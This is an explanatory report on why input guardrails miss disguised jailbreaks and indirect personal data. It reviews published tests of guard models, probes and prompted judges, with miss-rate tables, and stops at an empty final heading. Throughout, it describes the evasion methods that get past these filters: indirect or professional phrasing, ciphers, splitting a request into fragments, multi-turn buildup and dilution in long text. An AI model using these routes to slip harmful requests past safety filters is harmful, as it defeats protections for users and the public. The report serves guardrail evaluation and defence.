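# Guardrail false negatives: disguised jailbreaks and indirect personal data

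## What an input guardrail does and what counts as a miss

A guardrail is a filter, separate from a large language model, that inspects the text going into the model or coming out. Organisations that offer language models to customers or staff use guardrails both to stop requests for dangerous or forbidden material and to stop personal data from going where it should not. The guardrail does not change the model it filters for, called the protected model. It allows a text, blocks it, masks part of it, or escalates it to a slower, more careful check.

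An input guardrail checks the user's prompt before the protected model responds. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the guardrail lets through a prompt it should have caught.

### One prompt, from user to log

Suppose a caseworker at a housing charity pastes a note about a client into the charity's AI assistant and asks for a summary. The note gives the client's name and mobile number. It also mentions that she drives the only school bus in a named village and that her brother died in a ferry accident last winter.

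The prompt reaches the input guardrail first. According to *Guardrails Process*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, an input rail (another name for an input guardrail) can reject the input, which ends all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. In this example, the guardrail replaces the name and number with placeholders and passes the altered text to the protected model, which writes a summary. An output guardrail then checks the summary and can edit or block it before the caseworker sees anything.

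Most systems also write a log, typically with the prompt, the guardrail's decision and the answer. If the log keeps the original prompt, it also keeps the name and number. *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system, OneShield Privacy Guard, that masks highly sensitive details before the platform stores the text or passes it to a model.

Larger deployments have more checkpoints. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists retrieval rails, which filter documents the system looks up to help the model answer; execution rails, which check calls to outside tools; and dialog rails, which steer the conversation. Input and output rails are the most common.

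Personal data can leak through such a system in two ways. The user may put it in the prompt, which passes it to whoever runs the model and into anything they store. Or the model may reveal in an answer personal data from its training or a retrieved document. An input guardrail runs before the model answers, so it can inspect only the prompt, and even an innocent question can draw out somebody's home address. OneShield screens both prompts and answers for this reason.

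### What each kind of filter sees

The simplest filters match characters using pattern rules, usually regular expressions (short formulas that describe strings). A rule might look for nine digits laid out like a US social security number, or for a word on a blocklist. These rules are fast, and anyone can read one and see why it fired, but they don't take meaning into account. Asthana and colleagues found that the pattern for German phone numbers overlapped with the one for India's Aadhaar identity numbers, and that the two could be told apart only from the surrounding text.

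A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to label stretches of text as names, places, dates and so on. It uses the words around each word, so it has a chance of telling Jordan the person from Jordan the country. Some products then score the labelled stretches in combination. OneShield, for example, treats a person's name together with a bank account number as highly sensitive.

The usual tool for catching harmful requests is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparative test of jailbreak guardrails, includes Llama Guard, which sorts unsafe text into categories of harm, and WildGuard, which gives separate verdicts on the prompt, the answer and whether the model refused. A guard model classifies text by its wording. Depending on its design, it takes a single message or the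 whole conversation so far as input, which matters when a user spreads a request over several turns.

An operator can also instruct a general-purpose model to act as judge, without fine-tuning it. SelfDefend, another system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, has the judge summarise what the user wants and then decide whether that amounts to a jailbreak. The judge sees the same text as a guard model and may understand more of it, but it costs more to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on filters for cyber-attack requests, that running a judge about as capable as the protected model on every interaction could double the cost.

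An input guardrail can also be a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies the activations at each token by a fixed set of learned weights and averages the results into one score for the prompt. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own filters, estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against roughly 8 billion for a separate small classifier. A company that rents a model through an interface normally cannot see its activations, so probes are mostly a tool for the firms that run the models.

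### Jailbreaks and identifiers

A harmful prompt can be a plain, undisguised request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to obtain content that the system's rules forbid, typically by disguising the request or otherwise working around the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start again with each new question.

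Personal data can contain direct or indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, passport number or email address, singles out a person by itself. An indirect identifier does so only in combination with other details. In the caseworker's note, the guardrail masked the name and mobile number, which are direct identifiers. It let through the bus route, the village and the brother's death, which are indirect identifiers that anyone living nearby would recognize as describing the client.

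Article 4(1) of *CHAPTER I General provisions* in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly". The definition includes identifiers such as names, identification numbers and location data, as well as factors specific to someone's physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The EU is revising the GDPR. Member states have agreed a negotiating position that would keep this definition and add wording on when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks with the European Parliament have not yet started.

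Details that identify no one separately can identify someone in combination. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) put out for consultation in July, gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. The details can also be about a relative or a device rather than the person they identify, like the brother's accident in the caseworker's note.

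"Indirect" can mean different things in the technical and legal literature. For the EDPB, identification is indirect when the holder of the data needs extra information, or methods or help from another party. The suit and the dog are each indirect identifiers in the sense used above, but under the EDPB's usage they might count as direct identification for whoever is watching the camera. The difference matters little for a guardrail, because the definition of personal data covers both.

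### Counting the misses

A tester judges a guardrail by running it on prompts whose correct label is known and comparing each label with what the guardrail did. There are four possible outcomes. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and use a guardrail that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The guardrail would catch 900 harmful prompts, miss 100, wrongly flag 9,990 harmless prompts and correctly pass the other 989,010.

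| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (caught) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false alarms) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 10%. Wang and colleagues call the miss rate on jailbreak attempts the "pass guardrail rate". The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail flags, 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

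More than nine in ten of this guardrail's flags are false alarms, even though its false positive rate is only 1%, because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Precision depends heavily on this mix. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same guardrail's precision is nearly 99%. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the proportions, although both still depend on which harmful and harmless prompts the tester chose. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here because it is 99.0% for this guardrail and 99.9% for one that never flags anything.

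The table also shows why operators don't learn the miss rate by reading the log. They can work out precision by reviewing the flagged prompts, but the misses are among the prompts that the guardrail allowed. Only about one in 9,900 allowed prompts is a miss, so a reviewer sampling them at random would have to read about that many to find one, and would have to recognise it on sight. Estimates of recall therefore come from labelled test sets, and their reliability depends partly on how many harmful prompts those sets contain.

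### Moving the threshold

Most filters produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter flags the input. The rows below show the same guardrail at three thresholds. The middle row is the example above. The other two are invented, though the direction of change is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | Misses | False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
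| Higher | 80% | 200 | 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
| As above | 90% | 100 | 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| Lower | 97% | 30 | 5% | 49,950 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate usually both rise, and neither can fall. Misses fall as recall rises. Precision usually drops because most of the added flags are on harmless prompts. In the table, avoiding the last 70 misses adds about 40,000 false alarms.

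Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, τ, with a formula. For each candidate value they measured error rates on several validation sets and kept the value with the lowest weighted average:

τ* = arg min over τ of Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

The miss rate on attacks had a weight of 5, false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2, and false positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50. A one-point rise in the percentage of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts ten times as much as the same rise in misses. The reasoning, in effect, is that attacks are very rare and an ordinary prompt should almost never trigger the filter.

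This is less lenient towards misses than it looks when one counts prompts instead of comparing rates. In the service above, one percentage point on the false positive rate is 9,990 harmless prompts, while ten points on the miss rate is 100 harmful ones. So with one validation set of each kind, the formula would count one missed attack as roughly as bad as a hundred false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues fixed the refusal rate in their comparisons at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. Their final system is a two-stage exchange classifier, which judges the answer along with the prompt. A probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute, so an attack the probe misses never reaches the second stage. A false alarm from the probe uses extra compute but doesn't by itself cause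 a refusal, so the operator can set a low threshold there. In a month-long live trial, the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

Some filters have no adjustable threshold. The prompted judges that Kramár and colleagues tested answer only yes or no, so the operator trades missed attacks against false alarms by choosing a model. Given the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 7% of the short look-alike security questions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and wrongly flagged 14%. The better choice depends on which kind of error matters more to the operator.

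### A miss under which policy?

None of these numbers can be calculated until someone has written down what the guardrail should catch. In the Google DeepMind test, security experts labelled as benign a set of prompts that resemble harmful ones, including a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. But a bank could reasonably forbid such questions in its customer chatbot, and letting this one through would then count as a miss.

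What counts as a miss also depends on the policy when a guardrail filters personal data. Asthana and colleagues contrast an office number that a company publishes for press enquiries with an individual's private number. Letting the office number through is a miss if the policy is to mask every phone number, but correct if the policy is to protect private contact details. If the charity's policy lists only names, phone numbers and email addresses, its guardrail handled the caseworker's note correctly. A test built on that list would report perfect recall, even though the guardrail let through information that is personal data under the GDPR. Readers therefore need to know which types of data a test covered to interpret a privacy filter's recall figure.

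A miss also does not always lead to harm. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the prompt and the protected model's answer then meets the harmful goal. Suppose an input guardrail misses 100 harmful prompts, the model refuses 80 of them, and an output guardrail stops 15 of the 20 answers that remain. A tester should record both the 100 misses and the five harmful answers that reach users. Estimating the second number by multiplying the layers' published failure rates is risky, because the prompts that get past the first layer are not a random sample. Their writers may well have designed them to get past the other layers too.

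The later layers help much less when a prompt contains personal data. If the charity's rule is that client details must not leave the organisation, the breach happens when the unmasked text reaches an outside provider. Even if the model declines to answer or the output guardrail blocks the summary, the provider already has the note.

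## Why input guardrails miss disguised harmful requests

A guardrail can catch nearly every harmful request written in plain words and still miss most disguised ones. The causes lie partly in the guardrail's training and partly in the input it receives, and a single prompt can involve several of them.

### Training on a narrower policy

Developers train a guard model on examples labelled under one list of harms, but operators often use it to enforce a different list. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that the first Llama Guard was both trained and tested on one list of six categories, and version 3 on a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. High recall in such a test is weak evidence that the model will catch requests that break other rules.

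The effect is large when the same filters are tested on several kinds of attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests four detectors on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information such as a password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or other material that the model processes for a user. The detectors are LlamaGuard 3, Meta's guard model; PromptGuard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier for jailbreaks and injections; Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge; and a probe that Fomin trained on that model's activations. The table shows the share of each category that each detector caught.

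| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Prompted judge | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Injections in tool results | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Extraction attempts | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Mixed datasets | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
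| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

LlamaGuard caught almost all the plain harmful requests, which its categories describe, but fewer than three in ten jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2 caught every extraction attempt but little more than a third of the plain harmful requests. Neither could be tested on tool results because their input formats have no place for an AI agent's tool descriptions, and more training examples alone would not fix that. The probe's lead is smaller than the table suggests, since it also flagged more harmless prompts than the others did. With its threshold set to match LlamaGuard's 3% false positive rate, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and 63.9% of plain harmful requests.

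An operator can give a prompted judge any policy, but the judge's recall depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text. A bare instruction to label each prompt safe or unsafe caught 11% of the injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts. Naming indirect injection in the instruction raised recall to 23.5%, with 0.5% false positives. Adding three worked examples instead raised it to 46%, with 3.5% false positives. Telling the model that it was a security analyst raised recall to 93%, but the judge then flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A fifth wording, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave no usable verdicts on adversarial prompts because the model ran out of space. A stronger judge than this small 2024 model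 may vary less with wording, but a recall figure for a prompted judge still applies only to the model and instruction tested.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on rules outside the lists they were trained on. The rules came from 17 regulatory sources, and the test requests that broke them were written in 13 language settings. On the simplest of these requests, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 34% and 44% of violations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts a written policy as input, caught 94%, but it also flagged 27% of matching requests that complied with the rule. Only models built to accept a policy received one, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from having the rule and how much from being a better classifier. Some of the rules also concern how organisations develop and deploy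 AI, which ordinary content filters were not designed to police.

### Datasets with a recognisable style

A classifier trained on public datasets can score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from. Fomin merged two of his 18 datasets because they were nearly identical in form. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious samples and five only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises the layout of the Enron email archive, for instance, can label every email in the archive harmless without considering its content.

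Ordinary cross-validation does not expose this. The tester shuffles all the samples, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Each dataset contributes to both training and testing, so a style learned in training still helps in the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester instead trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every dataset.

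Fomin compared the two methods by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. His probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the share of malicious-harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC also fell by 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.154 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.165 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

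The averages don't show how much results vary between datasets. Accuracy on one mixed collection of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not been trained on it, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, both widely used collections of harmful requests. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of a set of injections in tool results, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A buyer therefore can't apply a standard adjustment to a vendor's published score.

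It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from style. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset from features of the model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Among the 50 features with the most weight in one version of his detector, 14 lost more than half their weight when he left out one particular dataset, which suggests that they were shortcuts tied to that dataset. But deleting those 14 features changed the AUC by only a tenth of a point, because other features made up for them. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

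Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included training the detector so that the source dataset is hard to recover, weighting some samples more than others, and removing from the activations the 16 directions that best identify a dataset. The remedies changed overall accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on the tool-result set. Apparently, the signals that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the dataset signals damages the attack signals too.

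Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a classifier performs under distribution shift, when the data differ from its training data. It does not measure resistance to a tester who adapts to the classifier, and Fomin warns against treating a small gap as a guarantee of safety. The result also depends on which datasets are used, and similar datasets would make the gap look smaller than it is. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the shortcomings of existing guardrails, though his code and the data are public.

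Keywords are the most familiar kind of shortcut. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that training sets for defences often pair particular words with the attack label, so the resulting filter misses attacks that avoid those words and blocks harmless text that contains them. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence that a guard relies on a cue such as a keyword: the cue predicts the labels in a benchmark, the cue correlates with the guard's decisions, or changing the cue alone changes the decision. Only the third shows reliance on a shortcut, and only if the edit preserves everything relevant to safety.

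### Harmful intent in harmless words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran an experiment of that kind with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions. The blunt version states the aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version leaves it implied. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne then set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

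| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The protected model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, answered more requests as the guards became less likely to flag them. It answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form, counting a request as answered if at least one of eight attempts complied. To test whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that deserved an answer, Karne had the answers graded against the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form and answered in a softer one, 297 drew at least one answer that both graders rated harmful. The guards let through between 153 and 321 of the 344.

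At every level of wording, all four guards were more likely to catch requests the protected model refused than requests it answered. This is the worst pattern of misses for an operator, because catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds little protection. Filters that work from the protected model's own activations did no better. Two probes and a third internal monitor each let through 259 to 270 of the 344 requests. Gemma's internal signal of harm weakens when the wording softens, so a probe that relies on that signal becomes less effective. Combining filters helped little, because most pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

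Karne also tested whether blunt wording itself triggers a guard. He computed the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between blunt and indirect versions of the same requests, then added it to the activations for other indirect requests without changing the text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random shift of the same size had no effect, while a shift computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard apparently treats bluntness as a sign of harm regardless of subject. Karne describes this finding as consistent with his other results but not proof, because he tested only one guard with one method. All his requests were single messages in English.

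Karne's training experiments link this weakness to the style of the training data. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall on indirect requests that Gemma answers from 24% to 98%. But the guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because its fine-tuning data contained that style only in requests labeled unsafe. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut this rate to 1.1%, with recall at 89%. In another trial, he trained the guard on the original harmful requests and 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms. Recall on the indirect requests fell to 4% because the safe prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as harmless.

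Professional language can also hide intent. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote their rule-breaking requests as plausible official or technical enquiries, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 34% to 3% and Qwen3Guard's from 44% to 4%. Recall for gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the relevant rule, fell from 94% to 72%, which suggests that a written rule helps a guard classify requests by more than their tone. Labels are less certain for requests like these. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time across all its types of text, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English guard benchmark labels too much harmless content as harmful, which makes miss rates look higher than they are.

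### Text the guard cannot decode

Guard models are usually smaller than the models they protect, because every prompt has to pass through them. A large model may be able to interpret a cipher or unusual notation that a small one cannot. The guard then has to classify a prompt it cannot interpret.

A guard that misses a harmful prompt in encoded text may have failed to recover the content, or it may have recovered it and still labelled the prompt safe. Better training on verdicts could correct the second failure but not the first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate the two in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless prompts under 19 encodings. They first tested the general-purpose models from which the guards derive. Llama Guard's base model could not decode 12 of the encodings at all, and WildGuard's could not decode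 14. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts under any true cipher.

They then trained a probe on plain text to detect harmful content in each guard's activations, and applied it to the encoded prompts. At first the probe seemed to find recoverable content under 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. Much of this came from prompt length, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in length even after encoding. In the most dramatic early result, a guard appeared to decode a cipher but blocked none of the prompts written in it, yet its base model could not decode that cipher. After stricter checks, evidence of recoverable content remained for three encodings in Llama Guard and four in WildGuard.

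The clearest remaining evidence comes from harmful prompts whose characters were lightly altered but whose words were still recoverable. Both guards blocked most of these prompts. But in about 8 of 100 prompts for Llama Guard and 7 of 100 for WildGuard, the probe detected harmful content and the guard still classified the prompt as safe. Failure to decode therefore does not explain every miss on altered text. For true ciphers, Zhang and colleagues report the cause as unmeasured, because this kind of probe could overlook content stored in a more complex form. Failure to decode is still the likelier explanation where the base model cannot decode the text either.

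Two guards can also perform very differently on the same disguise. With one character-substitution disguise, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none. An operator can't infer one guard's coverage from that of another guard of similar size.

The obvious fix is to decode the prompt before classifying it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that a guard built this way caught 94.05% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts, 36% to 65% more than three existing guardrails. That figure does not measure false alarms. Missed attacks matter most when the protected model can decode a prompt that the guard cannot. To find these cases, an operator has to test the two models together.

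### Harm spread over turns, formats and answers

A guardrail that receives only the latest message cannot catch a request that seems harmful only in light of earlier messages. For example, a question about how long a medicine stays detectable in the blood is routine on its own, but suspicious after several messages about an elderly relative's will.

Giving a guard the whole conversation helps only if the guard can handle it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested guards on human-written conversations in which risk builds up over several turns. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.695, while a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model reached 0.997. Small guards can evidently do this task, at least on one set of conversations, so size alone does not explain the failures.

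Unfamiliar formats cause misses too. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 public safety cases in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They fine-tuned the same small Qwen3Guard model on these versions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were absent from the training data. On ordinary prompts and answers, the score changed by less than half a point on average. Because so few cases produced such a large gain, much of the original failure probably came from the form of the input rather than from unfamiliar kinds of harm.

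Pham and colleagues also compared the guardrails' confidence with their accuracy. For every public guardrail they tested, the two differed by more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format or policy. If a system escalates only uncertain cases, a harmful request that the guardrail confidently passes never reaches the more careful check.

Cunningham and colleagues found that users could also get a harmful request past Anthropic's earlier filters by splitting it into innocent-looking fragments within a single prompt. In other cases the prompt contains nothing objectionable, and the harm appears only in the answer.

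An output guardrail can check the answer itself, but it may still miss the harm. Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails on answers that break a rule without openly harmful phrasing. Qwen3Guard caught 3% of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the rule, caught 44%. The test was deliberately hard, with many borderline answers, so catch rates are probably higher in ordinary use.

### Language and length

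Most labelled safety data is in English, and developers often extend a guard to other languages by translating that data. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard intended for 100 languages. Its developers translated the training data into 13 of them and relied on similarities between languages for the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* cautions that English benchmarks cannot show that a guard's judgements carry over to other languages. Translated benchmarks are also incomplete, because they omit the idioms and local references that native speakers would use.

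English is not always the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. For 22 of the configurations, harmful answers were most common in English. Models in the Grok family gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, and failure to understand the question explained little of the difference. The study measured the models' own refusals, not separate filters, so it shows only that the usual ranking of languages can reverse. An operator needs test results for the guard it uses in each language its users write in.

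*LongGuard* (2026) reports that in direct tests of guards, recall on unsafe text fell by about 50 points on average as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words, while the share of safe text correctly passed fell by 1.3 points. On the longest inputs, four of the guards also failed to return a valid verdict in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases.

Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the harmful passage. The researchers lengthened some inputs with harmless text and others with repeated copies of the harmful passage. The gap in recall between the two grew from 9.4 to 42.4 points as length increased. The guards caught 73.7% of cases when harmful text made up at least half the words of a prompt, but 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. A long report with one harmful paragraph is therefore hard to catch even when nobody has tried to disguise the paragraph. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a harder case,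 in which the harmful material is scattered through a long document and its purpose emerges only gradually.

Checking a long text in pieces reduces dilution. Fomin ran PromptGuard 2 this way, dividing each input into 512-token chunks and keeping the highest score. But when a request's parts fall into different chunks, no single chunk contains the whole request.

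## How many adversarial prompts guardrails catch in published tests

Most published tests of guard models use prompts that are publicly available, including to the companies that train the models. A guard can therefore score well on prompts that were in its training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for this effect by adding 145 newly written prompts to 1,300 from public collections. The public prompts were mainly jailbreaks people had used on real chatbots in 2022 and 2023, harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, and ordinary chatbot questions. Most of the new prompts present a request as something respectable, such as academic research or a company's security check.

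### Old prompts and new ones

Young tested ten open guard models and compared the results on public and new prompts for nine of them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that an operator who expects new kinds of attack may be better off with the Granite model.

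These percentages measure accuracy, and the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall is a fairer comparison. The study reports recall only for all 935 harmful prompts together, but its other figures can be used to calculate a range for each set. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

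| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new | Harmless prompts handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 10.2% |
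| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |

Qwen3Guard's sharp drop reflects weaker detection, as it caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

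Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap between old and new prompts is of little use to an operator, because it caught only about half the harmful prompts in either group. It also wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about a third as many harmless ones.

The study also reports that smaller models beat larger ones within two model families. For example, LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version, but it also flagged far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Recall minus the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged is about 22 percentage points for the small model and 19 for the large one, which suggests that they differ mainly in how readily they flag a prompt.

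### Which new prompts got through

Young also breaks down the errors by category, pooling the models' verdicts. The miss rate here counts harmful prompts that a guard explicitly labeled safe. The error rate also includes cases where the guard gave no usable verdict.

| Category | Prompts | Miss rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: edge cases of policy | 10 | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| New: business framing | 28 | 87.3% | 96.8% |
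| New: social engineering | 10 | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| New: multi-step scenarios | 10 | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| New: research framing | 47 | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Public: jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Public: second jailbreak collection | 299 | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Public: JailbreakBench, by category | 100 | 7.8–24.4% | 8.9–27.8% |

Three of the new categories contain only ten prompts each, so a single prompt changes a model's miss rate in that category by ten points. Testing more models on the same ten prompts does not fix this. The study gives a margin of error of about eight points for the whole new set, far smaller than Qwen3Guard's drop.

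LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 7 of the 28 business-framed prompts, the most of any model. The pooled error rate implies that all the other models together caught one or two. But LlamaGuard-3-1B also mishandled more than a third of the harmless prompts, so catching a quarter of the business-framed ones is weak evidence that it recognised the disguise.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. In the sample prompts marked as harmful, one user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the supplier database, another asks how a company detects gradual wear in its machinery, and a third asks which household chemicals one should never mix. A fourth, a bereaved customer, asks a shop to accept a late return. A retailer might want its assistant to resist that plea, but an ordinary guard model's list of hazards doesn't cover it. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89,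 where 1 is perfect agreement), so they applied the labels consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that the guard models were designed to use the same criteria.

It is also unclear why the new prompts got through so much more often. Developers may have trained Qwen3Guard on the public prompts or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. But the new prompts also differ in kind and were chosen for their expected difficulty. Young acknowledges that unfamiliar style or a real difference in difficulty could explain the gap. Karne's experiment with blunt and indirect requests showed that wording alone can produce a gap this large. Telling the explanations apart would require new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

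### When a guard gives no verdict

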